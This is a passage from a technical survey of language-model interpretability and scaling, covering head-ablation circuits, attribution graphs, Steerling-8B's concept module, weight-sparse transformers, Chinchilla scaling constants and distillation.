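Here d is the length of the query, and the softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. The model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. Grouped query attention saves memory by making several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own query, so the heads in a group can attend to different positions, but they read from the same values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values in each layer, so seven heads share each set.

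Venkatesh tested models on the indirect object task, induction, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Induction means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if a random sequence contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, the model should predict B. The facts were either those that every model in the family knew or all those that the particular model knew. For each ability, Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and removed them in that order until the model had lost 80% of its performance. If this took few removals, the ability depends on few heads.

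| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the whole family knew | Facts this model knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no circuit found | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models needed fewer head removals in nearly every comparison, and the counts hardly changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In Pythia, the count for induction rose with size, but the count for facts the model itself knew fell from 135 to 4. Those 135 heads are 94% of the heads in the smallest model, so they probably do not form a circuit.

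Venkatesh concludes that large models with grouped query attention may be easier to study than people assume. That would matter because most leading models use this kind of attention or something similar.

### What the Qwen counts measure

The two families' counts are not directly comparable. Venkatesh explains in an appendix that removing one shared set of keys and values disables every query head that uses it. One removal therefore disables six or seven query heads in a Qwen model, but only one in Pythia. Measured in query heads, the indirect object task depends on six or seven in Qwen and two to five in Pythia, which reverses the result. For induction, the two to six removals in Qwen could cover up to 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in Pythia.

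Grouping query heads shortens the search. Qwen2.5-7B has 112 sets of keys and values to test, while Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 separate heads. But a researcher who finds the right set still has to work out what each of its seven query heads does.

A second problem is that, in the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for both the indirect object task and factual recall are in the first layer and, based on their head numbers, belong to the same group. Removing that group stops the model from working out who received the drink and from naming the capital of France. These tasks have little in common, so the group may do something basic that all later layers depend on. If so, removing it would disrupt both tasks without showing how the model performs either.

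Venkatesh's control does not rule this out. Removing a randomly chosen head from the middle of the model did no damage, which shows that the model can work without some heads, but not that the group in the first layer is specific to these tasks. A better check would be to remove the group and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. Venkatesh also removed heads by setting their values to zero, the method Wang and colleagues had found unreliable.

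If the group is needed for everything, that would also explain why the most important heads in Qwen stayed the same for easy and hard facts. Venkatesh presents this stability as an advantage for monitoring. The objection applies less to the induction result, because the heads with the highest induction scores are in later layers.

The paper also gives two different counts for the smallest Qwen model. Its text says that factual recall takes eight removals, but its table lists one. The difference matters because Venkatesh claims that recall changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, from a more distributed circuit to a single bottleneck. Other evidence for a change does not depend on this count. Removing all the heads in the first layer cut the smallest model's accuracy by 36%, compared with more than 90% in the two larger models. Still, three models are too few to show that the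 change is abrupt.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Isolating the effect of grouped query attention would require training otherwise identical models with and without it. The paper gives good reason to doubt that parameter count alone determines how widely an ability spreads across heads, but it does not establish that the type of attention does.

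### Circuits made of features

An attention head can do several unrelated things, so even a small circuit made of heads may be hard to interpret. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a method that uses features instead. The first step is to build a replacement model, in which a second network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward networks. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites activations, but a transcoder uses a small number of active features to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, so a concept that persists through ten layers may need only one feature.

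The replacement is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms for whatever the features miss, and copy the original model's attention patterns. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

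contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning removes about 90% of the features while losing about 20% of the explanation, but it often leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test their interpretation by changing features in the original model.

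*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest current model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so it was using a shortcut and two-step reasoning at the same time.

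These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually understand a graph in one to two hours, but needs more time to test that understanding. Those prompts are a few dozen words long at most, while a current model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

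The method was also less accurate on the larger of the two models. For the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an average error of 11.5% and used 88 features per token. For Haiku, the average error was 21.7% even with 30 million features, and the transcoder used 235 per token, which left almost three times as many active features to interpret. This is only one pair of models, but the result agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for sparse autoencoders.

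Some of the method's failures have little to do with size. Because the graphs take attention patterns as given, they do not explain why a model attends to one word rather than another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it was responding to a feature on option B, but not how it had selected that option. The older methods had at least identified the attention heads that make such choices in Chinchilla. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

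### Features shared between languages

The larger model's circuits were simpler in one respect. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and recorded which features were active for each version. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

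Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were often shared. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially clear for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, whose languages do not share an alphabet. This provides some of the evidence needed to support Olah's curve, since it suggests that the weaker model's concepts were less unified as well as fewer.

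Shared features save researchers work only if they play the same role in each language. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features that the researchers had labelled multilingual were active in all three languages. But only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. A researcher who had traced the English circuit would know a lot about the Chinese one, but would still have to check it.

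### Circuits that appear with size

Larger models can also have circuits for things that smaller ones don't do. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced feature circuits in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models continued "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already be planning to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed.

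In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promoted "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The middle-sized models had the same kind of features, but often too few were active. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features' activity by five, these models did much better. The mechanism therefore seems to develop gradually. A study of the 4-billion-parameter model would have given a fair idea of how the larger one works, though a study of the smallest model would have found almost nothing.

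Models that planned in one task did not necessarily plan in another. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyming word before starting a line, then writes the line to end on that word. The larger Qwen3 models represented the sound they had to rhyme with, but showed little sign of shaping the rest of the line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the tasks where planning most reduces training loss. If so, larger models will have more of these separate mechanisms, and explaining one will not explain the others.

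Simpler circuits may stay similar across a wider range of models. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for two-step questions like the one about Dallas looks similar in Claude and in Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model from another company.

Hanna and Ameisen describe their work as the largest study of feature circuits in open models so far, but its largest model has half a percent of Kimi K3's parameters. The obstacle was a lack of transcoders for larger open models. The analysis itself needs little computing power, since their experiments take about a day on one graphics processor. They mention recent work suggesting that neurons could serve as the parts of a circuit instead, which would make transcoders unnecessary. Cammarata's claim that neurons are mostly legible also supports this idea. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, however, transcoder features were considerably easier to interpret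 than neurons, even when the researchers counted only the neurons' stronger activations.

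## Whether models can be trained to be readable without losing performance

Researchers use transcoders and sparse autoencoders to look for readable structure in models that weren't trained to be readable. Developers could instead train a model to be readable from the start. The traditional objection is that such a model would perform worse. If the loss in performance grows with scale, the most capable models will always be opaque, but if the loss is small, their opacity is partly the developers' choice.

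### Rudin's case against the trade-off

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes the older attitude, in which many practitioners kept opaque models for their accuracy and explained the predictions afterwards. DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated the belief behind this attitude with a chart in which accuracy fell as explainability rose.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) called the trade-off a myth and pointed out that DARPA's chart was not based on data. Her argument is mainly about structured data, where each input already means something, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. On such data, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. For example, COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes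 more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so that comparison doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. But Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods did not predict re-arrest noticeably better than interpretable ones either. Readability can also improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results let the team find errors in the data, and fixing these improved performance much more.

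Rudin also objects to explaining opaque models afterwards. A perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the model's decisions. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language. A single token means little by itself, and no short list of inputs determines the next word. Even for images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, repeats that there is no evidence of a general trade-off, but accepts that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, especially in extremely small models. Sparsity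 here means having few terms or rules. Rudin's own method for finding short lists of rules makes the exchange explicit by minimising

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. So if "readable" means "short", making a model readable usually lowers its performance. Performance might not drop if a model can be large and still use concepts that people recognise.

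### Teaching a model 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, which offers its model through a product called Clarity, has tried the second approach. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to make its predictions partly from concepts with human-readable labels.

The team needed labelled text to teach it these concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with words or phrases for their topic, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 whose tags did not belong together, and merged clusters that meant nearly the same thing. This left 33,732 concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing. A smaller model then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

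The team also tested whether people recognised the concepts by showing nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 of them. In 55% of responses, the annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they were incoherent. In a second test, annotators who didn't know who had written each label rated how well the labels fitted the words. The library's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels that other people had written. The labels therefore describe the words well, but some of the underlying concepts are not very clear.

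### Splitting each score into three parts

An ordinary transformer turns its final list of numbers directly into scores for the possible tokens. In Steerling, a concept module first splits the list into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here h is the list, k the part from known concepts, u the part from discovered concepts and r whatever is left over. Each known concept has its own direction. The module estimates how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1, multiplies its direction by that strength and adds up the results to get k. It calculates u in the same way from about 101,000 further concepts, which start without labels and which the model learns during training.

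The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·w + u·w + r·w

where w is the output layer's list of weights for that token. Suppose "goal" gets 5 from known concepts, 3 from discovered ones and 1 from the remainder. Its score is 9, and a user can divide the 5 further, perhaps into 4 from a concept for football and 1 from a concept for ambition. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one score.

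The three parts always add up to h because r is defined as whatever the other two leave out. They would add up even if the labels were meaningless. Whether the labels mean anything depends on training, in which the model learns to predict text and the concept labels at the same time. The labels apply to whole passages, so the module combines its estimates for individual tokens into one probability for the passage. If a concept has a probability of 0.5 at each of two tokens and 0 elsewhere, its probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Training also pushes the discovered concepts to account for what the known ones miss and penalises overlap between the two. It removes r at random so that the model learns not to depend on it.

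Steerling is also a diffusion model, so it writes by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens instead of always producing the next token. Because its training gives the mask the meaning "no information here", the mask is a natural neutral input for Integrated Gradients. Ordinary models have no such input, so attribution methods have to use one that never appeared in their training.

### Metrics and scaling laws

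Madsen and colleagues use four metrics. Concept loss is the error in predicting which concepts a new passage contains. Concept independence loss measures how strongly the known and discovered parts vary together, and is zero if they have no linear relationship. Concept contribution is the share of a score that comes from concepts:

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

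For "goal" this is 8/9, or 0.89. Known concept alignment tests the labels. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each sampled concept's label matches the tokens that the concept's direction promotes most.

The team then trained a range of smaller models, with 10 million to 5 billion parameters before adding the module. Some were diffusion models and others ordinary next-token predictors. They fitted each metric m to training compute C with the formula

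m(C) = e ± A × C^(−b)

where e is the value the metric approaches with unlimited compute, A sets the distance from it and b sets how quickly that distance shrinks. The sign is plus for metrics that should fall and minus for those that should rise. For concept contribution in the diffusion models, e is 1 and b is 0.134, so ten times the compute removes about 27% of the remaining shortfall.

All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model. But the formula explained only part of the variation between models, with R² between 0.49 and 0.75 (1 would be a perfect fit). Two models can use the same compute in different ways, one with more parameters and the other with more text. A second formula therefore separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

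m(N, D) = e ± (A₁ × N^(−a) + A₂ × D^(−b))

This raised R² to between 0.62 and 0.94. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with model size, alignment improved mainly with data, and contribution depended on both. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger model has more room to keep concepts apart, while more text makes clearer what each concept means. The first point fits the geometry of superposition. The results also mean that a developer with a fixed budget faces a tradeoff, because a larger model trained on less text would have better-separated concepts that matched their labels less well.

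The table shows what each formula predicted for Steerling-8B from the smaller diffusion models, and how Steerling scored before the team trained it to follow instructions.

| Metric | Better if | Improves mainly with | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | size | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | size | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
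| Concept contribution | higher | both | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | data | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs reports that three metrics landed close to their predictions and that independence loss was better than predicted. This holds for the simpler formula's predictions. But the formula that fits the smaller models better predicted an independence loss of 0.62, and the actual value was 2.5 times that.

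The two formulas also give different upper limits for alignment. For diffusion models, the first gives a limit of 3.92 out of 5, barely above Steerling's score, and the second gives 5. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that several of these limits are poorly determined. The models with a concept module that they used for the fits span only a factor of about 30 in compute, although the paper describes its range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling used nearly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models.

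### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. If anything, the gap narrowed with more compute. Ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it in the next-token models, and by 12% and 15% in the diffusion models.

Some of this is probably an artefact, as the team points out. The concept library was the same size for every model, so the module made up about 89% of the smallest one and limited its performance. In Steerling it makes up only 4%. The fits are also too uncertain to show what happens at much larger scales. Taken literally, they imply that next-token models would eventually reach a loss of 1.19 with the module and 1.86 without it, which would make readability a large advantage. The trend is good evidence that the penalty did not grow among the models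 tested, but weak evidence of how large it would be in a frontier model.

The team also compared Steerling with six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the average of the six models. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but lower than Llama 3 8B (60.0) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3). After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a partly different set of tests, about 26% below the average of five competitors.

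These models differ from Steerling in their training data as well as their compute, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the performance lost by adding the concept module. A fairer test would compare Steerling with another 8-billion-parameter model that had the same data and training but no concept module. The team made such comparisons only at smaller sizes. The other models were also one to three years old by August 2026, so matching them would not have put Steerling near the frontier.

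One of the team's smaller experiments does show a loss of performance. They trained a model with a backbone of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the remainder. Without it, all information had to pass through the concepts, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its gain over guessing. The team kept the remainder in Steerling. A readable module seems to reduce performance only slightly as long as the model can send some of its information around it.

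### What improves when the metrics improve

These results don't contradict the finding that larger models needed bigger dictionaries and had more neurons to explain, because the metrics apply only to the concept module, which an ordinary model doesn't have. Two of the metrics, concept loss and independence loss, are also part of the training objective, so their fall with more training isn't surprising. The objective also encourages what a third metric, contribution, measures. Alignment is the most interesting metric because training doesn't directly reward it.

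The module also sits after the rest of the network. If Steerling predicts "Austin", the split can show that a concept for Texas contributed to the score, but not how the model's 8 billion parameters derived Texas from Dallas. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Someone tracing circuits would still have to explain all the earlier layers.

Concept contribution can be misleadingly high because it counts discovered concepts, which have no labels from the library, as fully as known ones, and because it is calculated without regard to sign. If known concepts add 10 to a score, discovered ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 95%, even though removing the remainder would halve the final score from 2 to 1.

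Concept loss on its own also gives little idea of how well the module finds the few concepts that are present. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage it was tested on, so for nearly all of the 33,732 concepts the right answer is "absent". If other passages are similar, giving every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.002, the same as Steerling to three decimal places.

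A concept that the module detects well may still contain information that its label doesn't mention. The paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but a user who read the label would misunderstand why the model made its prediction.

Changing the concepts also changes the text, which is better evidence that they matter. When the team added a concept's direction to Steerling's activations, a judge model found more of that concept in the output. At first this made the writing noticeably worse, so they trained Steerling to respond to such changes. Its combined score for concept and quality rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version, so the module had no clear advantage for control alone.

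Steerling's training run also shows that more training does not always make a model more readable. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then slipped, while independence loss rose sharply in the final third. The team blamed a schedule that masked too many tokens late in training and gave the model fewer correct concept labels. Their small-scale tests had not revealed the problem. Further training lowered independence loss to the 1.55 in the table, but teaching the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.86, so known and discovered concepts are less separate in the version people would talk to.

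The company has released the model, so outsiders can examine all this. An especially useful test would apply the same circuit-tracing or neuron-description method to two models that differ only in whether they have a concept module. If the one with the module were easier to explain in its earlier layers as well, the benefit would extend beyond the module.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the whole network instead. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every entry in the list of numbers that passes between layers, which makes it easy to spread a concept over many neurons. The researchers trained models in which most of these connections have a weight of zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In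 their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, whereas very few weights in a mixture of experts are zero.

The models learned from Python code. To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value and counted the connections inside. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

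The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects that a token is an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model needs it. This explanation is much shorter than the one Wang and colleagues gave for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, which involves 26 attention heads, though the quotation mark task is easier. It is also more detailed because it describes individual weights.

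A second circuit passed a harder test by letting Gao and colleagues predict how the model would fail on new inputs. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging the result over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and lead the model to treat nested lists as flat ones. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers had not made readable. Predicting a failure in this way is close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding a network.

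These are the best cases. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working through each by hand. In circuits for more complex tasks, many concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

### How the trade changes with size

With the total number of parameters fixed, increasing sparsity by setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting text, a loss that Rudin and her co-authors would expect.

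Making the models wider eased this tradeoff. When the researchers increased the total number of parameters but kept the number of nonzero ones the same, the models became more capable and their circuits became smaller. A wider model has more neurons, so the same number of connections means fewer per neuron, and they can be arranged in more ways. This is one of the few controlled experiments in which a larger model was easier to interpret, although the two models were the same size if only nonzero parameters are counted.

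Adding nonzero parameters was harder. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable far beyond tens of millions of them, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, partly because current hardware and software handle scattered connections inefficiently and partly because many neurons stop working during training. If that ratio held at larger sizes, a sparse model could need up to 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations to match Steerling-8B, which already trailed its competitors. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

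The researchers expect some of this inefficiency to be permanent and think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They hope instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for the same circuits in larger, ordinary ones. The bracket experiment gives some reason to think this could work.

They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, connecting the two with small networks called bridges that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. For frontier models, the researchers suggest training a sparse partner on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because covering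 everything would take too much computation.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, tested whether people can interpret the remaining weights one at a time, without first choosing a task. A circuit explains a weight's role in only one task, and the same weight may do something else in another. The paper examined one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and an ordinary model both trained on simple stories, and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed the paper's interpretability checks, far more than in the ordinary ones. But all of these models are small, so the result does not show that sparse training can overcome the limit Gao and colleagues reached.

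## How smaller models come to match larger ones

Sparse training has only worked on small models so far, so its value depends partly on how much small models can do. They have improved a great deal since 2021. By 2024, some models with 8 billion parameters did better on standard tests than older ones with 180 billion. Developers achieved this mostly by using more and better training text and by having small models learn from large ones.

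### The case against counting parameters

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The recent models they listed ranged from Google's BERT, with 340 million parameters, to Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion. They also pointed out that much smaller versions of BERT, such as the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT, kept the original's performance and sometimes exceeded it.

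"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" accepted that transformers kept improving with more parameters and more text. Its main objection was that the models did well on tests of language understanding by exploiting superficial cues, so higher scores did not bring anyone closer to machines that understand language. It also objected that building ever larger models used a lot of energy and drew researchers away from other approaches. It recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document. Small models have since improved largely by doing the opposite and learning from far more text than anyone could read.

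Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, went further and disputed that scale drove improvements in performance. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better in connection with laws that single out models by training compute. Such laws assume that more compute means more capability and risk.

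Hooker's recent essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises the essay's main examples: Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models and found a systematic trend of small models beating much larger ones.

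In both of these pairs, a newer small model beats an older large one, which is good evidence that parameter counts are a poor way to compare models from different years. A larger model built with the newer methods might do better still, so these results don't show that size has stopped helping. BLOOM was also easy to beat because it was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B.

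### Training for longer

Until 2022, developers used most of their extra computing power to add parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, and results taken partway through a long schedule understate how well a model can do in a shorter run.

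Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text.

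Researchers at DeepMind concluded that Gopher, the company's 280-billion-parameter model, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. They then built that model, Chinchilla, with the same compute. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and also beat a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

The table shows the formula applied to Gopher, Chinchilla and a model with the size and training data of Llama 3 8B. The last column uses different constants, explained below.

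| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss | Loss with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 | 2.02 |
| 70 billion | unlimited | 0.083 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| 8 billion | unlimited | 0.175 | 0 | 1.86 | 1.99 |

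By the original formula, the 8-billion-parameter model has a lower loss than Gopher and nearly matches Chinchilla, because its extra training text makes up for its small size. With about 26 trillion tokens, it would match Chinchilla. But no amount of text would bring its loss below 1.86, while a 70-billion-parameter model's loss could fall to 1.77. Longer training lets a small model catch up with a large one that has stopped training, but the large one could also be trained for longer.

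Training the 8-billion-parameter model would take more computation than training Chinchilla, about 7.2 × 10²³ operations compared with 5.9 × 10²³, assuming six operations per parameter per token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company also has to run the model, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The smaller model saves about 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it would make up for its extra training computation after processing roughly a trillion tokens, which a popular service would do quickly.

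### The dispute over the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the models from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the same formula again. They got

L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

and found that the published constants did not fit the data. Part of the problem was rounding. The original exponent for text was 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The DeepMind team had also averaged errors where it should have summed them, which made its fitting software stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

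The main advice still holds with the corrected constants. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the published constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the method in several ways and also found the advice robust. In 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* extracted the data again and also found that parameters and text should grow equally, but with more than forty times the uncertainty DeepMind had reported.

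But the correction matters a lot for small models. With the new constants, the 8-billion-parameter model does worse than Gopher, and even unlimited text would leave it at 1.99, worse than Chinchilla's 1.97. The predictions from the two sets of constants differ by 0.01 for Gopher but by 0.07 for the small model. The small model's 15 trillion tokens are 30 times the largest amount in the experiments, so its prediction depends almost entirely on extrapolating the curve beyond the data. Neither version is a reliable basis for deciding whether a heavily trained 8-billion-parameter model can match Chinchilla.

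The formula also can't explain Hooker's first example. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.88 with the original constants and 1.93 with the corrected ones. Both are better than the predictions for Llama 3 8B, so longer training alone should not have put Llama ahead. Either Llama had an advantage the formula leaves out, such as better training text or a better design, or the tests favoured the newer model.

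### Learning from a larger model

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the part of a larger model's advantage that a smaller one could recover with more data from the part it could never recover in the same training setup. By the original constants, an 8-billion-parameter model could recover all of Chinchilla's lead with more data, but by the corrected ones it could recover only part of it.

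Small models may eventually be able to learn even the second kind. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, small models had enough neurons to represent a solution to rare tasks but failed to learn them, because training had used those neurons for common tasks. A different kind of training could therefore teach a small model things it would never learn from ordinary text.

Distillation is the best-known way to make a smaller model match a larger one. The smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of the larger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in a 2015 paper. They argued that the scores a teacher gives to wrong answers contain useful information. Suppose a text breaks off after "She poured the tea into her", and the teacher gives the words "cup", "mug" and "shoe" scores of 4, 2 and 0. In ordinary training, the student would learn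 only that the next word was "cup". The teacher's scores also show that "mug" would have been reasonable and "shoe" would not.

The usual softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that almost hide the difference between the two wrong words. Distillation therefore divides the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying it:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of word i and the sum runs over all the words.

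| Temperature | cup | mug | shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The student then trains on a combination of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × (−log q(correct word)) + α × T² × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here p is the teacher's softened probabilities, and q is the student's ordinary probabilities in the first part and its probabilities at the teacher's temperature in the second. The weight α sets the balance between learning from real text and learning from the teacher. Raising the temperature T shrinks the second part's effect on the parameters by a factor of about T², and multiplying that part by T² restores it.

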